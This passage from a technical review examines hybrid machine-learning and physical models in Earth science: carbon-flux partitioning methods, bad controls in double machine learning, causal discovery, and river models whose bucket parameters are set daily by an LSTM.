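FLUXNET, the worldwide network of towers, publishes GPP and respiration from two standard methods. The night-time method, from 2005, fits a temperature curve to the NEE of dark hours:

Reco = Rref × exp[ E0 × ( 1/(15 + 46.02) − 1/(T + 46.02) ) ]

T is the air temperature in °C, Rref is respiration at 15 °C, and E0 sets the sensitivity to temperature. Unlike Q10, this sensitivity declines as the air warms. With an E0 of 200, respiration grows 1.9-fold between 5 and 15 °C and 1.6-fold between 15 and 25 °C. The method uses one E0 for the whole year and a new Rref every few days to follow slow changes such as leaf growth. Applying the curve to daytime temperatures gives daytime respiration, and subtracting the measured NEE from it gives GPP.

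The night-time method separates the two fluxes by assuming that respiration follows the same curve in daylight as in the dark. It also has to use night-time data to estimate respiration at temperatures that mostly occur by day, and weak winds make many night-time measurements unreliable. Glauch and colleagues examined 32 European towers and found that the method gave a negative GPP, which is physically impossible, for a median of 10% of daytime records.

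The daytime method, from 2010, takes only E0 from the nights. It fits the remaining parameters to daytime NEE, using the same temperature curve for respiration and a curve for the response of photosynthesis to sunlight:

GPP = α × β × SW / (α × SW + β)

SW is incoming shortwave radiation (sunlight). GPP at first rises by α for each unit of light, then levels off towards a ceiling of β, which the method lowers when the air is dry. The assumed shapes of the two curves determine which of the possible splits of NEE the method chooses. If either shape is wrong, errors in GPP and respiration can offset each other and still give a good fit to NEE.

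### Separate inputs and a second target

Tramontana, Migliavacca and colleagues replaced both curves with neural networks in *Partitioning net carbon dioxide fluxes into photosynthesis and respiration using neural networks* (2020). One network calculates respiration from air and soil temperature, soil moisture, wind, the day of the year and average nighttime NEE. The other calculates light-use efficiency (the uptake per unit of sunlight) from sunlight, air dryness, air temperature, soil moisture, wind and a few seasonal measures. GPP is this efficiency multiplied by sunlight, so it is zero at night. They trained both networks together to predict NEE.

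The separate inputs help because the respiration network cannot respond directly to light. But both networks receive air temperature. At 12 °C, night-time records determine respiration. If there are none near 32 °C, the networks can raise GPP and respiration together on an afternoon that hot and still fit the data almost as well. Cohrs and colleagues note that training this kind of model from different random starting weights can produce different fluxes, most clearly in extreme conditions.

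In *Two for one*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2022) added measurements of fluorescence, the faint glow that chlorophyll gives off after absorbing sunlight, which tends to rise and fall with photosynthesis. They trained a third network to predict fluorescence from the estimated GPP, humidity, air temperature and soil moisture. The training loss combines the errors in NEE and fluorescence, giving less weight to whichever is more uncertain. They tested the model at three towers and on simulated data, and trained it 1,000 times from different starting weights to see how much the fluxes varied. They found that fluorescence improved the estimates of respiration, especially at high temperatures, and that only the model with fluorescence captured the sudden drop in GPP after a harvest.

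However, fluorescence does not formally remove the ambiguity. If the GPP and respiration networks both add 5 units on every hot afternoon, NEE stays the same, and the third network, which also receives air temperature, can learn to subtract the 5 before it predicts fluorescence. A fixed formula linking fluorescence to GPP would prevent this, but Zhan and colleagues left the relationship free so that they could learn it from the data. The improvement they found probably depends on training favouring simpler relationships over such cancellations.

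### Photosynthesis as the direct effect of light

Cohrs and colleagues turn the partitioning into a causal question, asking how much a change in light would alter NEE if temperature and moisture stayed the same. Their hybrid model is

NEE = −LUE(X) × f(SW) + Reco(X)

The outcome is NEE, the treatment is sunlight after a transformation f, and LUE is the light-use efficiency. X contains the day of the year, air temperature, vapour pressure deficit (the dryness of the air) and, where a tower measures it, soil moisture. *Double machine learning for geosciences* (Cohrs, Varando and colleagues, 2023), an earlier summary of the work, calls the approach a causally interpretable version of the daytime methods.

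In the assumed graph, season is a confounder because it affects both sunlight and NEE. Temperature, dryness and soil moisture are mediators because sunlight warms and dries the air and soil, and these changes affect NEE. Cohrs and colleagues control for all of them to obtain the direct effect of light. This approach is valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both a mediator and NEE.

For example, suppose an ecosystem has a respiration of 3 in the dark at 10 °C. By noon the sun has warmed it to 20 °C, respiration is 5 and GPP is 20. NEE has gone from 3 to −15, so the total effect of light is −18, made up of −20 from photosynthesis and +2 from the extra respiration that warming caused. Controlling for temperature assigns the 2 units to respiration and gives a GPP of 20. Warming also affects photosynthesis, but this effect stays in GPP because the efficiency is a function of temperature.

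Comparing moments that differ in light but not in X determines the split. Suppose two half-hours have the same date, temperature and moisture, but f(SW) is 10 under cloud in the first and 20 in sunshine in the second, and NEE is −4 and −14. NEE falls by 10 when f(SW) rises by 10, so the efficiency is 1. GPP is then 10 and 20, and respiration is 6 in both cases. Respiration is in effect what NEE would be with no light and everything else unchanged.

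### The light curve and the boosted trees

The model requires the effect of light to be proportional to f(SW), but photosynthesis levels off in strong light. Cohrs and colleagues therefore first fit the daytime method's light curve, plus a constant for respiration, to the NEE of each 15-day window. They use each fitted curve to transform the sunlight of only the middle five days, then move the window along. Because f(SW) is already an estimate of GPP, the efficiency they estimate afterwards acts as a correction factor that varies with date, temperature and moisture.

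They then apply the DML procedure for varying effects separately to each year at each tower, using boosted decision trees for the two first-stage predictions and for LUE(X).

Respiration comes from the plug-in estimator, which reuses these trees and here takes the form

Reco(X) = E[NEE | X] + LUE(X) × E[f(SW) | X]

If the average NEE for some combination of date, temperature and moisture is −9, the average f(SW) is 15 and the efficiency is 1, then respiration is 6, the same value as in the comparison of two half-hours.

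DML protects the efficiency estimate, but not the respiration estimate, from small errors in the first-stage trees. If the trees predict an average NEE that is too high by 1, the respiration estimate is also too high by 1, unless an error in the predicted light offsets it. The average is also hard to learn because the trees that predict NEE do not have light as an input, and light causes most of the daytime variation.

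Fitting the light curve to NEE before DML means that the treatment already contains information from the outcome. The standard theory for DML does not cover this, and cross-fitting cannot fix it if the curve was fitted to all the records in the window. With only three parameters per window, the curve probably fits little of the noise. Its shape is a bigger concern, because each window has one constant for respiration although bright hours are usually warmer. If GPP rises from 16 in moderate light to 20 in strong light while respiration rises from 4 to 6, net uptake rises only from 12 to 14. The fitted curve then rises by about 2, although photosynthesis rises by 4.

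At a given X, the efficiency can rescale the light curve but cannot change its shape. Suppose the curve in the example with two half-hours were flatter, giving 12 under cloud instead of 10, and still 20 in sunshine. The efficiency would then be 10/8, or 1.25, GPP would be 15 and 25, and respiration would be 11 instead of 6. Both curves fit the two measurements perfectly. The causal graph does not specify the curve's shape, so the equifinality now comes from the choice of light curve.

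### Recovering simulated fluxes

Cohrs and colleagues first tested the method on data simulated from the real weather at 36 towers. They calculated GPP as sunlight multiplied by an efficiency that depended on temperature and dryness, and simulated respiration in a similar way to the Q10 experiment. They added noise in proportion to NEE, so at a noise level of 1 the typical error is as large as the flux. The table shows the median share of variation explained (R²) across all site-years, where a site-year is one year at one tower.

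| Noise level | GPP | Respiration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.940 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.751 |

The method recovered GPP almost perfectly and tolerated a lot of noise. Even without noise, the typical error was 0.86 micromoles per square metre per second for respiration and 0.32 for GPP, although respiration is usually the smaller flux. The respiration error in the noise-free test must therefore come from the trees and the plug-in formula.

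The simulation was an easy test in one important respect. The effect of light was proportional to sunlight, so Cohrs and colleagues used sunlight itself as the treatment and did not need to fit a light curve. The results therefore do not show how well the method works when the curve must be fitted to the same NEE data. The simulation also met the method's requirement that respiration not depend on light.

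### Agreement at 36 towers

Cohrs and colleagues compared four methods with one another on real data from the same 36 towers that Tramontana and colleagues used. The table gives the median R² between the methods' half-hourly fluxes.

| Methods compared | GPP | Respiration |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime and night-time | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Neural network and daytime | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Neural network and night-time | 0.93 | 0.85 |
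| DML and daytime | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| DML and night-time | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| DML and neural network | 0.95 | 0.63 |

All the methods agreed closely on GPP, which is unsurprising because GPP is zero at night and follows sunlight by day. DML was especially close to the daytime method, which Cohrs and colleagues expected because both use the same light curve. They attribute DML's weaker agreement on respiration to the plug-in estimator. They suggest that a new model trained on NEE with the light effect removed could do better, and could even include sunlight as an input. But if respiration varied with light in such a model, that would contradict the assumption used to identify GPP as the whole direct effect of light.

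Nobody has measured the true daytime fluxes at these towers, so the table shows only how well the methods agree with each other. Some of that agreement comes from shared assumptions and data. The two standard methods use the same temperature formula for respiration. The neural network receives the average night-time NEE as an input, and the night-time method is fitted to the same nights, which probably helps explain the high R² of 0.85 between them.

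Tramontana and colleagues showed how much the seasons contribute to such figures by removing the daily averages and comparing only the changes within each day. The R² between the network's respiration estimates and those of the standard methods fell to between 0.2 and 0.25, while the standard methods still agreed with each other at 0.68. The network estimated lower daytime respiration than the standard methods in late spring and early summer, but the NEE data are not enough to tell which estimate is right.

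The clearest difference in favour of the hybrid models came after rain. In July 2010, rain fell on a grassland at Santa Rita in the south-western United States after two dry months. Sudden moisture activates soil microbes, so respiration should jump. The night-time method showed respiration rising before the rain, presumably because its fitting windows included days from after it, and the daytime method showed a slow rise afterwards. The neural network and DML, which both had soil moisture as an input, showed a jump when the rain came. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which of the two had the larger jump. Tramontana and colleagues had already used the site for the same purpose and cautioned that they had tested only one event. Still, this is better evidence than the table, because ecologists had an independent reason to expect the jump.

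DML also learned that photosynthesis is less efficient in dry air. At Le Bray in France, the estimated efficiency declined with dryness and was highest between about 15 and 30 °C in each of four years. This agrees with plant physiology and with the daytime method, which has the effect of dryness built in. Cohrs and colleagues describe the partitioning as a proof of concept and accept that it may predict less well than pure deep learning.

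### Where the methods could all be wrong

Controlling for air temperature may not be enough to separate the effect of light from that of respiration. Tramontana and colleagues found that respiration at a given air temperature was generally higher in the afternoon and at night than in the morning, although some sites showed the opposite. A likely reason is that soil warms more slowly than air. DML controls for neither soil temperature nor the hour of the day. Suppose the air is at 15 °C at nine in the morning and again at nine in the evening. In the morning, f(SW) and GPP are both 12 and respiration is 3, so NEE is −9. In the evening it is dark and the soil is warmer, so respiration and NEE are both 5. DML would attribute the whole NEE difference of 14 to light and estimate the morning GPP as 14 instead of 12.

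Light may also reduce respiration directly. Leaves seem to respire less in daylight than in the dark, which is called the Kok effect. If daylight lowers respiration by 1 unit, the direct effect of light on NEE is GPP plus 1. The causal definition of photosynthesis then includes this drop in respiration, even if the graph contains every confounder. The night-time method has the same bias because it applies dark respiration to the day.

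The size of the Kok effect across whole ecosystems is still disputed. Tramontana and colleagues thought it might matter less than other sources of error, but *Constrained Carbon Partitioning* (2026) suggests that it may be substantial. The study used a physically constrained network at 36 towers in the United States and added measurements of water vapour, because leaves lose water through the same pores that take in carbon dioxide. In forests, savannas and grasslands, its annual GPP was 10% to 18% lower than that of the night-time method, and the study attributes the difference partly to the Kok effect. At the towers in Cohrs and colleagues' comparison, DML's average GPP was almost the same as that of both standard methods. If the lower estimates are right and apply there too, DML shares the standard methods' error.

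Glauch and colleagues show how far methods can diverge on the same data. Their model has separate networks for GPP and respiration and adds satellite images as input. To choose among splits that fit NEE equally well, it sets GPP to zero at night. It fit daytime NEE at least as well as the daytime method at most of the 32 towers, but the daytime method did better on frequently mown meadows. At a Danish beech forest, their model's respiration fell when the temperature rose above about 13 °C, whereas the night-time method's respiration kept rising. GPP shifted to compensate, so both splits were compatible with the measured NEE. Across the towers, the R² between their model's respiration and that of the standard methods ranged from about zero to nearly one.

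Researchers can check a partition against the truth only in simulations, and the result depends on how realistic the simulations are. In *A Protocol to Evaluate Carbon Dioxide Flux Partitioning Methods*, Cohrs, Nelson and colleagues (2025) made this test harder by using several detailed ecosystem models, with extreme events, noise and gaps in the data. Machine-learning methods estimated GPP better from one half-hour to the next and on unusual days. The night-time method captured GPP's seasonal trends better and gave the most reliable respiration estimates overall, though it missed sudden changes. The neural networks became unreliable when less than about 30% of a year's NEE data was available.

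These choices affect other research because scientists use the partitioned fluxes as data. *CarbonBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that extend tower measurements to the rest of the globe, uses GPP and respiration from the night-time method at 474 towers as its ground truth. A model can therefore score well on those two fluxes by reproducing the night-time method's errors.

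## What happens when the causal graph is wrong

DML takes the causal graph as given, so if the graph is wrong, the researcher may choose the wrong controls. The familiar mistake is leaving out a confounder. When a learner can handle hundreds of inputs, it is also easy to control for a variable that should be left out, which econometricians call a bad control. Cohrs and colleagues warn against two kinds of bad control: common effects of the treatment and the outcome, and mediators that share an unmeasured cause with the outcome.

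### Two bad controls worked by hand

In both examples, the treatment T and every noise term are independent and have variance 1. The first example has a collider, C:

Y = T + e
C = T + Y + v

Raising T by one unit raises Y by 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = 2T + e + v, so anyone who knows T and C also knows the sum e + v. The two noises have equal variance, so the best guess for e is half that sum, (C − 2T)/2. The best prediction of Y is therefore

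T + (C − 2T)/2 = C/2

and T has dropped out. A regression of Y on T and C gives T a coefficient of 0 instead of 1, and so does DML with perfect learners. More data only narrow the confidence interval around 0.

The second example has a mediator, M, and a hidden cause, U, also with variance 1:

M = T + U + w
Y = T + M + U + e

The direct effect of T is 1, and the total effect is 2, because T also raises M. Here M − T = U + w, so the best guess for U is (M − T)/2, and the best prediction of Y is

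T + M + (M − T)/2 = 0.5T + 1.5M

The estimated direct effect is 0.5, half the true one, because at a fixed value of M, a higher T goes with a lower U. Leaving M out gives 2, the correct total effect, but a researcher who wants the direct effect has to measure U.

Ecosystem models can easily have this structure. In the carbon-flux model, the treatment is sunlight, and air dryness is one of the mediators. Suppose rain moistens the air and also activates microbes in the dead leaves on the ground, which a probe deeper in the soil may miss. If two half-hours have equally dry air and one is much sunnier, the sunnier one probably came soon after rain, since otherwise the sun would have dried the air further. Its higher respiration hides part of the carbon uptake, so DML underestimates photosynthesis. Slow hidden causes, such as leaf growth, are less of a concern because Cohrs and colleagues fit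 each year separately with the date as a control, so their learners can pick up gradual changes.

### How few bad controls it takes

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2023), in *Double machine learning and automated confounder selection*, measured the damage in simulations. Each dataset had 1,000 observations, 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1. They used a version of double machine learning (DML) based on the lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. One lasso picks the variables that predict the outcome, another picks those that predict the treatment, and an ordinary regression then controls for every variable that either lasso picked.

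The average error was zero to three decimal places when the relevant variables were true confounders. Mediators without hidden causes were also harmless when the aim was to estimate the direct effect. The table shows the average error for two kinds of bad control. The "bridge" variables affect nothing, but each shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome. The "confounded mediators" share a hidden cause with the outcome, like M above.

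| Bad controls among the 100 candidates | Error from bridge variables | Error from confounded mediators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.054 | −0.134 |
| 5 | −0.105 | −0.401 |
| 10 | −0.120 | −0.534 |
| 20 | −0.128 | −0.641 |
| 50 | −0.134 | −0.728 |

A single confounded mediator among 99 irrelevant variables lowered the estimate by 13%, and ten such mediators more than halved it. The bridge variables did less harm, but a common rule of thumb, controlling only for what happened before the treatment, doesn't always exclude them. A bridge variable can come before the treatment and still be a collider of its two hidden causes.

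DML is sensitive to bad controls because its learners select variables that predict the treatment or the outcome, and bad controls usually do. With ten bridge variables, a simpler lasso fitted only to the outcome typically selected five controls, while DML selected ten. Their average errors were almost the same, so DML lost the advantage it had with true confounders. Neyman orthogonality doesn't help, because it concerns small errors in the learned functions. If the inputs include a bad control, the estimate can be wrong even when those functions are learned perfectly. Hünermund and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced the lasso with boosting.

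They also re-analysed American survey data that Blau and Kahn had used to estimate the gender wage gap in six years between 1981 and 2011. Blau and Kahn had left out marital status because unmeasured influences on women's decisions about work probably also affect whether they are married. An ordinary regression with their 50 controls gave a gap of 22% in 1981 and 13.5% in 2011, and DML gave similar results. When Hünermund and colleagues added marital status, DML selected it in all six years. The estimated gap was then on average about a tenth larger than in the ordinary regression, and in 2011 it was 15.0% instead of 13.5%.

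This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true gap. The change may also have a simpler explanation. The survey identifies married women as wives but lists men as household heads by default. If the marital variable is therefore the same for every man, the adjusted gap compares men with unmarried women, which is a different comparison.

Researchers sometimes include many controls to make it more plausible that they have covered every confounder. Hünermund and colleagues call this circular, since DML already assumes that all the controls are suitable. They recommend choosing a small set of controls, justifying each one, and using machine learning to find the shape of its influence. Cohrs and colleagues do roughly this, with two to four controls per model.

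### Why a good fit gives no warning

In the collider example, T alone explains 50% of the variation in Y. Adding C raises this to 75% but lowers the estimated effect of T from 1 to 0. In the mediator example, adding M raises the variation explained from 40% to 85%, but the coefficient on T then matches neither the total nor the direct effect. A modeller who chooses inputs by predictive accuracy on held-out data would include both bad controls.

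Such variables can still help a forecast, as wet ground helps predict rain. *Causal Local States* (2026) adds that when two variables share a hidden cause, an algorithm that correctly finds no arrow between them would discard information that improves the forecast.

### Checking a graph against data

Some graphs have consequences that researchers can test. Suppose a graph has arrows from rain to soil moisture and from soil moisture to respiration, but none from rain to respiration. Once soil moisture is known, rain should not help predict respiration. If it does, either the graph lacks an arrow or the moisture record is inaccurate.

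Neither worked example allows such a test. A researcher who mistakes C for a confounder draws arrows from C to T and Y and from T to Y. This graph and the true one both connect every pair of variables, so neither implies an independence that data could contradict. The same is true of the graphs of T, M and Y, with or without the hidden cause.

Even when a graph can be tested, the results are hard to interpret. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, note that no general test of conditional independence keeps its false-alarm rate for every kind of data, so even a correct graph will fail some tests. They therefore compare a graph with copies that have shuffled variable names. If a graph fails three of its ten tests, and only 1% of the shuffled copies fail three or fewer, it matches the data much better than chance. Their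 method also counts how many copies imply the same independences as the original. If most do, as with the fully connected graphs above, the tests provide almost no evidence about the graph.

Eulig and colleagues found that being better than random was "a surprisingly high bar", which both experts and algorithms failed to reach in many settings. Even a graph that meets this standard may not be good enough for estimating an effect, because it can easily have one arrow wrong, and one bad control was enough to bias the estimates in the simulations.

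Sensitivity analysis accepts that a hidden cause may exist and asks how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In a linear regression, the size of the bias is

bias = (sY / sT) × √( RY × RT / (1 − RT) )

Here sT is the standard deviation of what remains of T after removing the influence of the controls, and sY is the same for Y after removing the influence of T and the controls. RT and RY are the shares of those remainders that the hidden variable would explain. In the mediator example, sY² is 1.5, sT² is 2/3, RY is 1/3 and RT is 1/4, which gives the bias of 0.5. According to Hünermund and colleagues, Chernozhukov and others derived limits on this bias for machine-learning estimates in 2022.

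If the residuals of temperature and respiration at Neustift again have a correlation of about 0.3, the formula implies that a hidden variable would have to account for about 27% of the remaining variation in each to explain away the whole temperature response behind the Q10 of 1.41. To bring Q10 down to 1.32, the end-to-end estimate, it would need to account for only about 6% of each. The stronger hidden variable seems unlikely at a site where season is already among the controls, but the weaker one, perhaps soil moisture, is quite possible. Sensitivity analysis cannot show whether such a variable exists, but it shows how strong one would have to be, and researchers can debate whether that is plausible.

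A placebo check tests whether the estimate moves after a change that should not affect it. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, mentions adding a random extra cause to the graph. This can expose an unstable estimation procedure but not a bad control. In the collider example, adding any number of random variables to the controls leaves the estimate at 0.

A more demanding placebo test uses a treatment that cannot have had an effect. For example, next week's temperature cannot influence tonight's respiration. If DML still estimates an effect with tonight's temperature and season among the controls, the controls have probably missed something that changes slowly, such as soil moisture. Passing this test is only mildly reassuring, because it would not detect a hidden cause that comes and goes within a day.

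### Learning the graph from data

Causal graphs usually come from domain knowledge, but researchers also try to learn them from data, which is called causal discovery. One family of methods starts with links between all variables and deletes the link between any two that turn out to be independent given some of the others. PCMCI is a widely used version for time series.

Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2023), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, used the first stage of PCMCI to choose inputs for a hybrid climate model. A climate model's grid is too coarse to represent individual clouds, so their reference model runs a small cloud simulation inside each grid column. This takes a lot of computation, so they trained neural networks to replace the simulation. There were 94 possible inputs, mostly temperature, humidity and wind at 30 heights,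 and 65 outputs, each with its own network. The directions of the causal arrows were known because the inputs come earlier in time, so the algorithm was needed only to select which inputs to drop. It kept 48 on average.

On held-out data, the networks with selected inputs did about as well as those with all 94. They differed when they ran inside the climate model for a year. With all the inputs, the tropics were too cold and the tropical rain belt split in two, while with the selected inputs the climate stayed close to the reference. But an earlier network trained on the same data with all the inputs had not had these errors. The selection also did not help in a climate 4 °C warmer, where both versions did poorly.

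Reading the selected links as causal also requires that no common cause is missing, and there was no true graph to check the links against. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues chose how strictly to select inputs based on how well the resulting networks predicted. That is reasonable for building a climate model, but prediction error favours inputs that stand in for the true causes.

Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Causality guided machine learning model on wetland CH4 emissions across global wetlands*, studied methane at 30 towers in bogs, fens, marshes and wet tundra. They used PCMCI to measure how strongly each of 13 variables drove emissions, then penalised a neural network when its weights on the variables differed from those strengths. The correlation between predicted and measured emissions was 0.90 to 0.92, depending on wetland type, against 0.86 to 0.91 for an ordinary network. The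 two networks differed much more in a simulated soil warming of 1 °C. Bog emissions rose by 21.8% in the constrained network and 4.9% in the ordinary one, and fen emissions rose by 10.1% and 2.7%.

These results are good evidence that models with similar accuracy can disagree about warming. They are weaker evidence that the constrained network is right, since Yuan and colleagues had no measurements from warmed wetlands to compare it with. If emissions from the bogs kept rising at the same rate, 10 °C of warming would increase them sevenfold, which seems steep. The networks also differed in architecture, so the causal penalty may not explain all of the difference between their predictions.

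The learned strengths have problems too. To keep the calculation stable, Yuan and colleagues removed the influence of only the three strongest confounders for each link. The 13 variables included photosynthesis and respiration. If those values came from a standard partitioning method, respiration was calculated partly from temperature, and its apparent influence on methane may partly be that of temperature.

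Rivers can be used to test such algorithms because water flows downstream, so the true graph is known. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected five years of flow records from 1,160 stations in Germany and tested how well several methods recovered which stations feed which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, PCMCI scored 0.65 on randomly chosen groups of five stations. A simple rule, that the station with less water feeds the one with more, scored 0.75. The best method, a linear model that checks whether one station's past helps to predict another, scored 0.80. When Stein and colleagues removed a station that fed several others, creating a hidden common cause, no method scored above 0.72.

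PCMCI did better on some other sets of stations and may do better in other fields. Rain falls on many river stations at once, and the time water takes to travel between them changes with the flow, whereas PCMCI assumes a fixed delay. The task was easier for the climate networks because the order in time was known. But ecosystems also have shared weather and changing delays, so the wetland study may be more like the river case.

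Buijsman reports that another method, which uses neural networks to score candidate graphs, is unstable. In 100 runs on the same data, it found one true arrow 54 times and its reverse 35 times, and it included one false arrow 95 times. Newer methods handle far more variables. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems*, recovered the links of a simulated chaotic system almost perfectly and then analysed air pressure at 10,512 points. They describe the resulting links as sensitivities of a predictive model, which can suggest mechanisms but are not effects of interventions. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026), a review, warns that applying standard discovery methods directly to Earth system data can easily produce spurious conclusions. It also describes newer methods that combine several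 datasets and allow for hidden variables that differ between them.

### The objection that a graph is only another assumption

If data can rarely confirm a graph, and algorithms cannot reliably learn one, a critic may say that causal hybrid modelling only replaces one unverified assumption with another. Instead of assuming that θ means what it seems to mean, the modeller assumes the graph that gives θ that meaning. Buijsman accepts the premise, noting that the same data give different results under different graphs. Hünermund and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's phrase "no causes in, no causes out" to make the same point.

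The usual reply is that a graph lets others dispute its assumptions, and the cases here support this. Blau and Kahn gave their reason for leaving out marital status, so other researchers could put it back and see what changed. Cohrs and colleagues published their graph for Neustift, so an ecologist can object that it omits soil moisture and mowing, and can say which measurements would settle the question. A modeller who draws no graph still makes causal assumptions, because choosing the neural network's inputs means choosing which variables to control for.

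The reply works best for small graphs drawn by people who can defend each arrow. It is much weaker for the climate model, where an algorithm chose about half of 94 inputs for each of 65 outputs and nobody argued for the links one by one. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues found that the overall pattern agreed with known physics, but thousands of individual links are too many to debate. A diagram can also make a guess look more certain than it is. As a safeguard, researchers can estimate the effect under every graph that competent critics would accept and report all the results. If the estimates disagree, more data of the same kind will not resolve the dispute, but an experiment that changes the treatment might.

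## River-flow models whose parameters are set by a neural network

People can debate each arrow of a causal graph when the physical part of a hybrid model is one equation with one parameter. This is harder for river models, whose physical part is a chain of equations with many parameters, and in some hybrids a neural network changes all of those parameters every day. Hydrologists have mostly supported the physical interpretation of these hybrids by showing that they predict river flow accurately and agree with quantities, such as soil moisture, that were not used in training. Experiments on British rivers have shown that a model with absurd physics can do well on both tests.

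### Buckets and a network that controls them

Hydrologists often represent a catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, as a few linked stores of water, or buckets. Rain and melting snow fill the buckets, evaporation and plants remove some of the water, and the rest drains into the river. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, used a conceptual rainfall-runoff model of this type called SHM, in which eight parameters control five stores. One store holds snow, one holds soil water, and three feed the river at different speeds. The slowest of these three supplies the baseflow, which keeps a river running in dry weather.

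Two formulas do most of the work. The first determines how much of the water that enters the soil passes on to the slower stores:

outflow = inflow × (s / smax)^β

Here s is the amount of water in the soil, smax is its capacity, and β is a parameter. If 20 mm of water enters soil that is half full and β is 2, a quarter of it, 5 mm, passes on. With a β of 1, 10 mm would pass on. The second formula determines how fast a store drains:

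q = s / k

A store that holds 100 mm of water and has a k of 50 days releases 2 mm on the first day. Traditionally, hydrologists search for the parameter values that best reproduce a river's past flow and keep them constant.

In the hybrid, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) sets the parameters. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries forward numbers, called hidden states, as its memory. It reads the daily rain, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that evaporation and plants would remove if the supply were unlimited), along with fixed facts about the catchment, such as its soil and climate. Each day it produces eight numbers, which the model rescales to plausible ranges and uses as that day's parameters. Hydrologists call these dynamic parameters. End-to-end fitting adjusts the network's weights until the flow from the buckets matches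 the measured flow, without using target values for the parameters.

The weather therefore affects the predicted flow by two routes, through the water in the buckets and as an input to the network. Temperature also acted by two routes in the respiration model when it was an input to the network, and there the data could not determine Q10.

### Promise and warning from American rivers

Hydrologists usually score flow predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

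NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measured flow from its mean)

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the average flow. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, tested versions of HBV, a widely used bucket model, on 671 American catchments. HBV with constant parameters, which a network had estimated for all the catchments together, reached a median NSE of 0.628. A hybrid in which an LSTM reset two parameters every day reached 0.715, close to the 0.72 of an LSTM alone. A version of the hybrid with constant parameters already scored 0.694, so most of the gain did not come from the daily changes. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, points out that the hybrid averaged sixteen copies of HBV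 and attributes most of the improvement to that.

The hybrid was attractive because it also gives values for soil water, groundwater, snow and evapotranspiration, whereas the LSTM gives only the flow. A forecaster could use these values to explain that a flood was severe because the soil was already wet or the snow was melting. Feng and colleagues compared the hybrid's evapotranspiration with satellite-based estimates that they had not used in training. The median correlation was 0.85, against 0.79 for ordinary HBV. They took the improvement as a sign that HBV lacks a memory of the vegetation's state, which the dynamic parameters supplied.

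But Feng and colleagues also warned against overusing dynamic parameters. An LSTM is so powerful that, if it controlled parameters throughout the model, the hybrid would probably be accurate but lose its physical meaning, and might "revert to being an LSTM variant". They advised letting a network control only a few parameters, each for a physical reason, and keeping others, such as the k of a groundwater store, constant.

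### Deliberately bad physics

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested that warning on 669 British catchments. They trained on data from 1980 to 1997, tested on data from 1998 to 2008, and let the LSTM reset every parameter daily. They then repeated the experiment, replacing the physical part of the model with each of two worse ones.

The first was a single bucket with two parameters, the drainage constant k and a factor that scales evapotranspiration. It represents almost nothing about a catchment except that water is conserved. In the second, called NonSense, water passed through the slow baseflow store, then a faster store, then the soil, and from there into the river, whereas in a real catchment water reaches the soil first. The table shows the median NSE for each structure, and the median correlation between the soil moisture in each hybrid and an independent estimate.

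| Physical part | NSE with constant parameters | NSE with an LSTM | Soil-moisture correlation of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | – |

With constant parameters, the structures scored in the order a hydrologist would expect. With the LSTM, the single bucket slightly outperformed SHM, and the nonsense hybrid predicted better than the carefully calibrated SHM in 60% of the catchments. Results were similar in 60 catchments with little human influence, where the nonsense hybrid scored 0.82 and SHM with constant parameters scored 0.76. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues concluded that researchers should be careful about using such hybrids to compare conceptual models, especially when judging by accuracy alone.

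Even with a single bucket, the physical-looking equation q = s/k excludes almost no flows when the network can choose k freely each day. The allowed range for k was 1 to 500, so if the bucket holds 100 mm, the network can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 mm a day.

The flow doesn't determine how much water is in the bucket either. Suppose one bucket holds 50 mm and the river carries 5 mm, so k is 10. Another bucket that holds 150 mm gives the same flow with a k of 30. The next day is dry, 1 mm evaporates and the flow falls to 4 mm. The buckets now hold 44 and 144 mm, so k has to be 11 in the first and 36 in the second. If k can keep changing, the two buckets can stay 100 mm apart indefinitely and still give the same flow. If k had to stay constant, the first bucket would release 4.4 mm on the second day and the second 4.8 mm, so flow measurements could help to identify the storage.

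Conservation of water still constrained the hybrids. The SHM hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM alone. Most of these 44 were also the worst catchments for SHM with constant parameters, which suggests errors in the rainfall or evapotranspiration records. An LSTM can learn to correct for a rain gauge that reads too low, but a model that conserves water can't release more than the recorded rainfall supplies.

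### Soil moisture as a check

The independent estimate in the table comes from ERA5-Land, a global dataset of land conditions. The SHM hybrid had a median correlation of 0.86 with it, although the training used no soil-moisture data. The nonsense hybrid reached 0.85, and SHM with constant parameters also reached 0.86, so the check could not distinguish a sensible structure from an absurd one or show that the network had improved the soil store.

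This is what one should expect from the water balance. In any model that conserves water,

change in storage = rain − evapotranspiration − river flow

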